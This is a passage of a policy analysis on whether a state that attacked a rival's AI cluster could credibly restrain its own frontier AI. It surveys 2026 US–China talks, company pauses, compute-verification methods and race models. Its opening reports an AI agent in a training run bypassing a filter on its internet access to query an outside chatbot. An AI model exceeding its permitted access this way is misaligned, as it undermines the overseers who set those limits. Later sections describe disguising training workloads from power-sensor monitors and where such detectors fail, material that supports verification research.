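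OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The company promised to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It would resume once confident in its new safeguards. A few days later, Reuters relayed a newspaper report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

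These pauses show that a frontier developer can stop expensive work at short notice, which some sceptics of any slowdown had doubted. They are weak assurances to China, because each company decided for itself when to pause and when to resume, and its American competitors could carry on. China also could not count on another pause. In February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

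Some companies have since promised more openness. After Amodei called in September for the industry to pace itself, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. This would help outsiders see what the companies are building, but it would not limit what they build.

The closest thing to a state measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These terms do not limit the size of the models a company can train. The accord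 is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

As of late November 2026, no public agreement limits how capable an AI the United States or China may build. The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other about accidents and to keep people involved in military decisions.

The talks go back to Trump's visit to Beijing in May, when the two leaders agreed to hold a dialogue between governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a notice on the Chinese government's website. At that stage, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, urged the two sides to exchange technical practices, leave export controls out of the talks and avoid anything like an arms-control negotiation.

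Trump ruled out such a negotiation before Xi's return visit in September. He expected AI to be a big topic but wrote, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China wanted the same. He added that the American guardrail was the Justice Department. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reported that Xi asked at the White House for AI to stay "under human control". That wording is compatible with a limit on development, but Xi did not propose one.

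*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts from that summit, which are short and nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents, but neither mentions a limit on training, chips or research. The White House called the technology SI and promised another exchange "by November", while the Chinese State Council kept the term AI and wrote "in November".

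If B's training run failed and B suspected sabotage, A could use the incident channel to deny it or explain what it had done. But according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the American side of the talks, said he expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended something close to this. Shared testing methods might make both countries'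 models safer, but each country would remain free to build any model that passed the tests.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not defined them, according to a Romanian report, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. By the next day he was calling them "joint guardrails". WGCU noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

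Bessent also told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved*. They also have not said which actions count as major. The agreement goes further than the understanding President Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024, that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both understandings restrict how each state may use AI but not what it may build.

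Bessent was careful to separate the Shenzhen agreement from the AI race. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead", because American frontier laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that competition would not affect the military agreement.

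An American government that wants to stay ahead could not accept a common cap on compute that let China catch up. It could in principle accept restoring the earlier ratio of American to Chinese compute after an attack, since that would keep it ahead. China has not said which form of matching it wants. In October its foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A single rule for all countries would suit the one that is behind, but Wang gave no number and offered no limit on Chinese laboratories.

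Each side can also read the other's interest in talks as weakness. In May, Bessent said Washington could hold talks because "we are in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators later gave the opposite reason, that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If an offer to talk invites such different readings, a vague offer of restraint probably would too.

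A binding American limit would more likely come from Congress than from this president. Trump has said he will not permit rules that "control or stifle" AI, although after Shenzhen he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations". Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, and one Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. That is one member's position so far, and Trump could veto such a bill.

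## How could the target check the attacker's restraint?

In Germany after 1919 and Iraq after 1991, the stronger side inspected the weaker one. If a coercing state, A, promised to limit its own frontier AI, its weaker target, B, would have to do the inspecting, by sending people or instruments into a country that had just attacked it.

A would have good reason to worry that B's inspectors could bring home information about its data centres, since A recently used the same sort of information to destroy one of B's. B has little power to insist on inspections, and may be unable to do anything if A turns inspectors away or expels them later.

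### Enough access to catch cheating, but no more

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this sort of worry is the main obstacle to arms control in general. An agreement needs enough monitoring to detect cheating, but inspectors may also learn how to attack the state they are inspecting. If they learn too much, their government may gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

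In their model, there is a lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating and a highest level that the inspected state can safely allow. Suppose the inspecting state, B, needs at least a 20% chance each month of detecting a violation, but the inspected state, A, feels safe allowing at most a 10% chance. They can't reach an agreement. If a new instrument could detect violations while revealing little else, A might accept up to 30%, and the two could agree on any level from 20% to 30%. The model implies that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, states could always find an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

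Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s fits the model. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office that was hiding the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons programmes, though he had suspended them by 1996. B could make the same mistake if A refused to open a site.

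Strong states have also feared what inspections would reveal. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for much more limited inspections. Under the treaty, a sensor at a missile factory showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

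Coe and Vaynman chose their cases from arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are strong evidence that the trade-off matters, but they can't show that it always outweighed domestic politics.

New technology does not necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that a technology can improve both monitoring and espionage. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this to AI. Even summary reports of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if B's analysts combined them with satellite images and hiring records. B could also store the reports and examine them later with better AI. If A reacts by sharing less, B becomes less certain and demands more access, which worries A further.

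### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. For each, they asked how easily an outsider can distinguish military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Wide use makes inspections riskier, because inspectors see more that is unrelated to the agreement.

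| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military use is easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: limits are easiest to check | Warships and aircraft: states rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Military use is hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections, but can tolerate them | Cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

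States could tolerate nuclear inspections because inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft from a civilian reactor. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from nuclear plants, but they mentioned no wider military risk.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the bottom right of this scheme, which they call the dead zone, and expect attempts to control it to fail. That forecast is mainly about separating military AI from civilian AI, which may well be impossible. Checking a limit on training would be easier for B, which would need to know whether A was training a large model, regardless of who would use it.

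A would still fear exposure. Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector who came to measure training could learn how fast A can mobilise compute in a crisis. A could move its military work to separate buildings, but B would then want to inspect those too.

### Finding the chips

Researchers had proposed most of the basic methods by 2024. That year Wasil and colleagues published *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, and Scher and Thiergart published the first version of a long catalogue now titled *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). More recent work has examined where the methods fail, and engineers have begun to test a few of them.

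Satellite photography needs the least cooperation from A. A large data centre produces so much heat that it needs distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that this makes sites above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips) mostly detectable. Below that size, the smaller a site is, the more ordinary it looks.

The last two columns of the table show how long each site would need for a training run of 10^24 operations, the cap in MIRI's draft agreement, and for one a hundred times larger. These times are based on chips running constantly at their rated speed, so real runs would take longer.

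| Size of hidden site | What a satellite could see | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100s | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 H100s | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 H100s | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 32 years |

Satellites could therefore help B enforce a limit on the very largest runs, but would be of little use for a low cap. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not think B could rule out even a 100,000-chip site if A hid it.

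Electricity records can reveal a building that draws a lot of power at a constant rate day and night. The building could be an AI data center, but some factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power this way, and American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States. The target would also need the attacker's power companies to share the records.

Neither method reveals what the chips are doing. A busy data centre might be training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. B could much more easily see that A had switched off a large cluster, since the building would stop giving off heat.

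*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of looking for data centres. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A register could record each new chip's movement from the factory to a declared site.

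Older chips make the attacker's restraint hard to check. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

B would also have to trust whoever supplied the figures. If A is the United States, the records would come from Nvidia, an American company, and from TSMC, whose home government is friendly to Washington. If A is China, the records would miss smuggled chips and might miss some that Chinese factories made.

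Location checks could help keep a register accurate. A chip answers a signal from a computer at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. B would learn that a chip had left its declared site, but not what it was used for there. Inspectors would need to count any chips that cannot answer such signals.

### Watching chips that A has declared

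Inspectors at a declared site could count the chips, check how they are connected, and ask for the operator's logs. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would monitor the site continuously. If they could not establish what some chips were doing, A would have to switch those chips off, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort at any site that inspectors control.

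A person walking between racks of chips can't see whether the chips are training a model or running one. A sensor around a chip's power cable can help, because a chip repeatedly stops during training to update the model, which leaves a pattern in the current it draws. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training from running a model and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not encountered before.

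They then tried to disguise training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested software on each disguise when it had seen only the others. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, but an added rule raised that to at least 98%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, showed the monitoring software only recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The software caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, with a median delay of 3 seconds. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording the permitted work, the software can later miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed. B would therefore need its own people present during the initial recording.

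These results are promising, but each study used a single chip, and neither tested its detector against an operator who kept adjusting the disguise. Kimpson's monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could respond only when thousands of chips raised alarms at the same time, as they should during a large training run, but this still needs testing.

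Stored records would let inspectors check a training run after it had finished. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for businesses that pay another company to train a model for them. It works as follows:

- During training, the operator saves intermediate results and a hash of each one. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
- Afterwards, the customer chooses a small part of the run to check.
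- The system confirms that the saved files still match their hashes.
- A protected area of a processor repeats that part of the calculation and compares the results.

B could use a similar method to check that A's declared runs were as small as A claimed, but this would not reveal a run for which A kept no records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests combining records with power sensors to detect such runs. If the sensors show that a cluster did 100 units of work and the records account for 80, A has to explain the other 20.

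B could also monitor the data that passes in and out of A's data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would hash all of a data centre's traffic and send only the hashes to B. A would keep the data itself. B could later pick hashes at random and require A to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to B. A splitter in the optical fibre would let A confirm that only the hashes were reaching B, so neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had built.

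If 0.1% of A's records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, but if only 0.01% were false, the chance would fall to 27%. The device would make it difficult to send the results of secret training out through the monitored cables, but it would not prevent the training itself. This makes it less useful against automated AI research, since a secret model could work for months inside the building before A needed to take anything out.

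Chips could also produce a record of their own work, protected by built-in security features. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually give the clearest view of what a chip does. But A might have to replace many of its existing chips, and B would have to trust the company that designed the chips. China, for example, would be relying on American chips for an accurate record of an American project. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the hardware methods best suited to treaties mostly need more research or are still speculative, while the methods that are ready for use have limited value for treaties.

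An AI inspector might examine much more while revealing much less to B. A and B would agree on a model and a question, run the model on A's records in a sealed room, and release only a verdict of "complied" or "did not comply". The sensor at the missile factory worked on the same principle. B would learn at most one bit of information from a single verdict, but could learn a lot from a thousand carefully chosen questions. B would also have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the model and that A had handed over all its records. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but he does not think it shows that the approach would work against a state.

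### People who might talk

All of these instruments can miss things that A's own engineers know. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States learned of most of Iraq's hidden biological weapons programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Baker and colleagues consider whistle-blower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple to set up. The usefulness of these measures depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

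Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 18% if 20 people know and 99% if 500 do. Each person's chance might be much lower than 1%, because an engineer who reported the project would be helping a country that their own government had recently attacked and might treat as an enemy. A neutral body that took reports in confidence might receive more of them.

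Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually build six largely independent ways of checking compliance. They expect that cheaters could evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. The table shows how far each method had come by late November 2026.

| Method | Does B need A's consent? | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | No | In use; reliable only for large sites |
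| Electricity records | Usually | Records exist, but other buildings look similar |
| Chip register | Yes, and the chipmakers' | Private estimates only |
| Location checks | Yes | Proposed; need chips that can answer |
| On-site inspectors | Yes | Could start soon after an agreement |
| Power-cable sensors | Yes | Tests on single chips |
| Stored training records | Yes | Design for commercial use, not treaties |
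| Traffic monitoring | Yes | A design; a demonstration device might take a few months |
| Chips that record their own work | Yes | Basic security features exist; stronger ones need research |
| AI inspectors | Yes | Small trials |
| Whistle-blowers | No, though A can punish them | Could start now; effectiveness unknown |

Most of the methods that could show what A's chips are doing need both A's consent and more development. A and B would find it hard to start that work in the weeks after an attack. Daley recommends testing these methods jointly before governments settle their positions, as scientists did for the nuclear test ban, though that work took two decades.

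### How soon would B find out?

Detection is useful only if it leaves B time to respond, so B has to discover a violation within A's breakout time, the time A needs to turn the violation into a decisive advantage.

Suppose B has a 20% chance of detecting a violation each month, independent of other months. The chance that B misses it for *n* months in a row is 0.8^*n*, so B catches a six-month violation about 74% of the time but a two-month violation only 36% of the time.

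Faster AI progress would move B from the better case to the worse one. In the table, A is assumed to need six months of work at the normal pace, and B is assumed to need a month to respond.

| Speed of A's progress | Breakout time | Chance B detects it in time | Chance B detects it with a month to spare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 6 months | 74% | 67% |
| 3 times normal | 2 months | 36% | 20% |
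| 10 times normal | 18 days | 13% | None |

To have a 74% chance of catching the two-month violation, B would have to raise its monthly chance of detection from 20% to 49%. That would probably require more intrusive access, so faster progress makes the trade-off between transparency and security worse.

A slightly simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's condition shows how much monitoring would deter A from cheating at all. Let *u* be the chance that A's secret project succeeds in a given month, and *m* the chance that B detects it in a month when it doesn't succeed. A loses the benefits of the agreement, worth *S*, if B detects the project or if it succeeds, because success gives it away. Success would leave A better off by *G* than being caught and punished. If the project costs little and A cares about next month as much as this one, A keeps its word when

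(*u* + *m*(1 − *u*)) × *S* is at least *u* × *G*.

Suppose *S* is 5 and *G* is 20. If the project has a 5% chance of succeeding each month, B needs a monthly detection rate of at least 16% to deter A. At a 10% chance of success, B needs 33%, and at 20% it needs 75%.

Treating each month as independent probably overstates B's chance of detecting a violation. A cluster hidden well enough to escape notice in January will probably escape notice in February too. Suppose half of all violations are so well hidden that B never finds them, and B has a 40% chance each month of finding each of the rest. B's overall chance of detecting a violation in the first month is still 20%, but its chance of detecting one that lasts six months falls from 74% to 48%.

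Governments would also have to decide how much risk to accept, a decision engineers can't make for them. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year for a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

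### Progress that leaves few traces

B could know everything about A's chips and still not know how good A's AI was. AI Frontiers makes this criticism of MAIM, under which states would watch compute, chips and data centres. Better algorithms and training data can matter as much as hardware. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the company had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors.

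B might see A buying chips for an ordinary cloud service and conclude that A was racing ahead, or see nothing unusual while A's researchers made a crucial discovery. The article adds that several laboratories spread across many sites would be hard to monitor, and that A could release false information to understate its progress. Even if B spied only to check on A, the spying could also help B copy A's methods, and A might treat that as a hostile act.

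More efficient training also makes hidden clusters easier to use. MIRI's draft cites a threefold improvement each year, at which rate a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years. The site would shrink from one that satellites can probably find to one that looks like any other commercial building. A and B would have to lower the compute limit regularly, and each lower limit would require closer monitoring. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities without a new training run if they use more computation on each answer.

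Secret military projects are a separate difficulty, because A would be least willing to open the sites that B most wanted to see. The 2015 agreement with Iran similarly provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for weapons. Coe and Vaynman defend this omission, arguing that Iran might have refused any agreement that revealed targets on those bases to its enemies.

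A possible compromise would allow A a fixed number of unmonitored chips for secret work. Inspectors could count the chips entering the building without learning what the chips were used for. With 1,000 H100s, A would need at least three years for a training run of 10^26 operations, but only 12 days for one of 10^24. The allowance would be tolerable if the agreement limited only the largest runs, but it would let A secretly break a cap as low as MIRI's.

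### Neutral inspectors or B's own?

A neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the trade-off between transparency and security, because it would see everything it needed and tell B only whether A had complied. Coe and Vaynman note that, in practice, both governments have to trust the inspectorate. B may fear that the inspectors would cover up for A, and A may fear that B's spies would join them, as American spies did in Iraq.

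Mutual inspection would require less trust in outsiders, since B would see the evidence for itself, but it works best between states with similar amounts to lose. After an attack, A would reveal more than it learned, because it has already located at least one of B's important sites, while B might be seeing the inside of A's for the first time. A might therefore be more likely to refuse.

A mixed arrangement looks more promising. Engineers from A and B could examine each instrument together before it is installed, and neutral staff could then operate the instruments and visit the sites. Daley suggests something similar, a technical secretariat that both countries govern. A mixed arrangement would need rules to stop A from vetoing a finding against itself, which MIRI's draft agreement lacks. No one has tried this for AI, so its advantage over the alternatives is still a matter of judgement.

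If A still refused to let anyone in, B would have to rely on satellites, spies, public records and people willing to talk. How much it could learn would depend on which country A was. According to AI Frontiers, security at American laboratories is lax, and Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate. China would therefore have a better chance of checking American restraint than the United States would have of checking China's.

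If the attacker wants the target to believe in its restraint without admitting inspectors, it should choose a limit that the target can see from outside. It could shut down a large cluster that the target already knows about and keep it off for a year. The target could confirm most of that with satellites, though the attacker might still be training elsewhere. A promise to use the same cluster only for permitted work would give the target almost no assurance unless someone could go inside to check.

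## Is matching restraint necessary, or would less do?

Shutting down a large cluster for a year would be an expensive way for A to reassure B, so A would want to know whether something cheaper could work. Libya in 2003 and Iran in 2015 both gave way to states that accepted no matching limit, so compliance doesn't depend on one. These cases leave untested the claim that A must accept matching limits on its own frontier AI before B will believe A's aims are limited.

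How much A must restrain itself depends largely on how long a lead B can tolerate. In the running example, A's lead after the attack is 6 + 12*r* months, where *r* is A's speed during the year that B loses. If B can tolerate a lead of at most *T* months, A has to keep *r* at or below (*T* − 6)/12.

| Longest lead B can tolerate (*T*) | Fastest speed A can keep |
| --- | --- |
| 6 months | None; a full halt |
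| 9 months | A quarter of normal |
| 12 months | Half of normal |
| 18 months or more | Full speed |

A full halt is therefore necessary only if B cannot accept a longer lead than it has already tolerated. B might refuse a longer lead if it thought A was a few months from automating its research. If B expects slower progress, a partial or temporary limit could be enough, or B may need no limit at all.

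### What the weaker assurances prove

A might also try to show that its motives are good without limiting its own AI. As with the costly signals discussed earlier, B should ask whether an attacker seeking dominance would have done the same.

Suppose A destroys only the cluster on which B was automating its research. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists other possible targets of a preventive attack on AI, including chip factories, power stations and the researchers themselves. Destroying the factories would have held B back for much longer, so sparing them is some evidence that A's aims are limited. But A may have spared them only because it feared a wider war. If B thinks a security-seeking attacker would spare the factories with probability 0.9 and a dominance-seeking one with probability 0.6, the probability it assigns to A being security-seeking rises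 from 0.3 to only 0.39. A may also have been unable to destroy more. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

A could announce what would make it stop, such as inspectors confirming that B has ended its automated research. Any attacker can say this, so the announcement proves little when A makes it. It becomes better evidence if B meets the condition and A then stops, even though A could have gained by continuing. A precise condition also makes it easier to notice if A adds a second demand. However, A could stop as promised and still be 18 months ahead of B.

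Sarah Kreps defends openness without limits, arguing in the same volume that the most dangerous period is when states can't tell how far their rivals have got. A faster, more transparent race might then be more stable than a slow, opaque one. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is itself dangerous because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Whether openness reassures B depends on what B sees. B could stop worrying about automated research if it saw that A had none under way, but if A was training at full speed, B would learn precisely how fast it was falling behind. B would at least get some warning, which an attacker seeking dominance would be reluctant to give.

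Approval from a wider coalition is better evidence for B the more independent its members are of A. If A's close allies expect to share in its lead, their approval is very weak evidence. Approval from governments that would also suffer under A's dominance is much stronger, particularly if A let them examine its intelligence about B's project. Some of them could also restrain A later. Taiwan, whose companies make advanced chips, and the Netherlands, whose companies make the machines that print them, could say in advance that they would cut off supplies if A went beyond its stated aims. Doing so would hurt them badly, and B might doubt that they would go through with it.

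A shared veto over the next stage of development would do the most to reassure B. A could keep training models but could not begin fully automated research without B's consent. A state seeking dominance would probably refuse these terms, so A's acceptance would be evidence that it had other aims. The veto would also protect B if A's government changed, provided that B had a real means of enforcing it, such as a share in an off-switch.

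A security-seeking attacker would still have reasons to refuse. B could withhold its consent until it had caught up, or demand concessions unrelated to AI in exchange. A third state outside the arrangement could start automated research first. The two governments would also have to define the stage, which is hard when a laboratory can reach a tenfold speedup while people still do a tenth of the work.

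The shared veto is a serious counterexample to the strict claim that matching restraint is necessary, since A could reassure B without taking a loss equal to the one it caused. But the veto works by limiting what A can build. Narrow targeting, a stopping condition, openness and outside approval all leave A's laboratories free to work as fast as they can, and none of these measures alone seems likely to satisfy a government that feared A's lead more than it doubted A's motives.

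### When would A hold back for its own sake?

B would need less proof of A's goodwill if it could see that caution was in A's own interest. In a RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled when caution is in a country's own interest. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for people on most or all tasks of economic and military importance. In their model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first.

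The first country to arrive gets a payoff of *W* and the other gets *L*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the added risk of misuse, war or losing control of the AI.

If the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*. That gain is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*W* − *L*), and accelerating costs *c*. Whether the gain exceeds *c* determines what kind of game the countries are in. The table uses *W* = 100, *L* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, so the gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. These numbers are invented because the study leaves the payoffs as symbols.

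| | Low risk (*c* = 10) | High risk (*c* = 25) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for it, 34 for the other | 51 for it, 19 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 35 each |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |

When the cost is 10, the countries are in the same trap as in the earlier racing game, and each gets 50 when it could have had 60. When the cost is 25, neither wants to accelerate as long as the other is careful. But if one country accelerates, the other wants to follow whether the cost is 10 or 25, because it will bear that cost anyway. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a shared belief in the danger makes cooperation possible, but that each country still needs a way to verify what the other is doing.

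The model does not include attacks, but adding one is easy. Suppose A has disabled B's cluster, and A's chance of being first is now 90% at the baseline pace and 95% if it accelerates. Accelerating gains A only 0.05 × 80, or 4, so A should slow down if it thinks the expected harm from the added risk is greater than 4. If A says it attacked because AI is dangerous and then rushes ahead, it is acting as though it thinks the danger is small. This is a stronger argument for self-restraint than the charge of hypocrisy, because it follows from A's own stated beliefs. However, it supports only a careful pace, not a halt. A could also reply that a third state is close behind, which a two-country model leaves out.

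The study also models a race that lasts many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries benefit from ordinary progress. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. In an example with *c* still at 10, ordinary progress is worth 3 per round to each country when both are careful and 2 when both rush, while a country that rushes alone gets 4. Mutual caution then holds if AGI has a 60% chance of arriving in each round, but not if the chance is 70%, because the threat matters less when later rounds are less likely. The threat also matters less if B's cluster has been destroyed, since B can then hardly threaten to accelerate.

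Repetition does not always help. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, starts from a single-round game in which mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, although cooperation would produce the most growth. In his model, repeated play, "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes each make the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse and loss of control. The two studies agree that shared danger is important but disagree about repetition, so neither gives A much reason to rely on B's patience.

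Sharing the benefits of AI could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game without slowing anyone down. If each country guaranteed the loser more, so that *L* rose from 20 to 60, the gain from accelerating would fall from 16 to 8, below the cost of 10. Kreps and colleagues mention technology-sharing as one of the rewards that Mueller thinks might make peace more attractive than attack. In principle, A could offer B a share of its gains in place of a matching limit, but A could stop sharing once it no longer needed B's cooperation. Giving B copies of A's models would be harder to reverse than giving it access to them, but A is unlikely to hand its best models to a country whose laboratories it has just bombed as unsafe.

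### Resilience in place of restraint

Mazarr wants to avoid the attack altogether. His alternative to MAIM, "Resilient Equilibrium", has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. The United States would gather as much intelligence as it could about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and about the risks of accidents and misuse. It would keep investing in AI so as not to fall decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its data centres, power grid and society much harder to disable.

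The restraint in this plan applies to attacks and to the use of AI. Mazarr suggests that the United States show restraint with new capabilities, so that others don't think it means to subjugate them, but he does not ask it to build less. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace between the nuclear powers depended on neither being able to strike first and escape retaliation, while MAIM would keep states permanently ready to strike first.

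His case depends on AI progress being gradual. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and thinks discoveries will often take years to produce real power. If he is right, B can tolerate a long lead, and A needs to offer little proof of its own restraint. He accepts that a single obvious threshold would change this. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's measure of how much of its research Claude leads has risen without any visible threshold, but a rival that had lost a year would not see six months of such a steep rise as gradual.

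Frelinger and Mueller also rely on resilience in their AGI Rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026. They want the United States to protect its AI industry against attack and to develop defences against an adversary's fast-changing military AI. The aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the race takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. They say the strategy is not meant to win the race or restrict its pace.

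Both proposals come from people who want to avert preventive attacks, so they are of little use to a state that has already carried one out. A can't reassure B by promising not to pre-empt its progress if A did so a month ago. Resilience is more useful to B. If B had spare capacity and could recover in 3 months instead of 12, A's lead would grow only to 9 months even if A developed at full speed, and B would have less need to know A's intentions.

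Resilience also has drawbacks. Mueller notes in his earlier chapter that a state pays for most defences in advance, and that the enemy can then attack whatever weak point remains. Some attacks on AI would be so cheap that an attacker might try them even with a tiny chance of success. Several of the measures that Mazarr recommends, such as hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, would also make it harder to check whether a state was obeying a limit. If A dispersed its chips for protection, B could reasonably suspect A of preparing to train in secret.

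### If limits can be checked, why attack?

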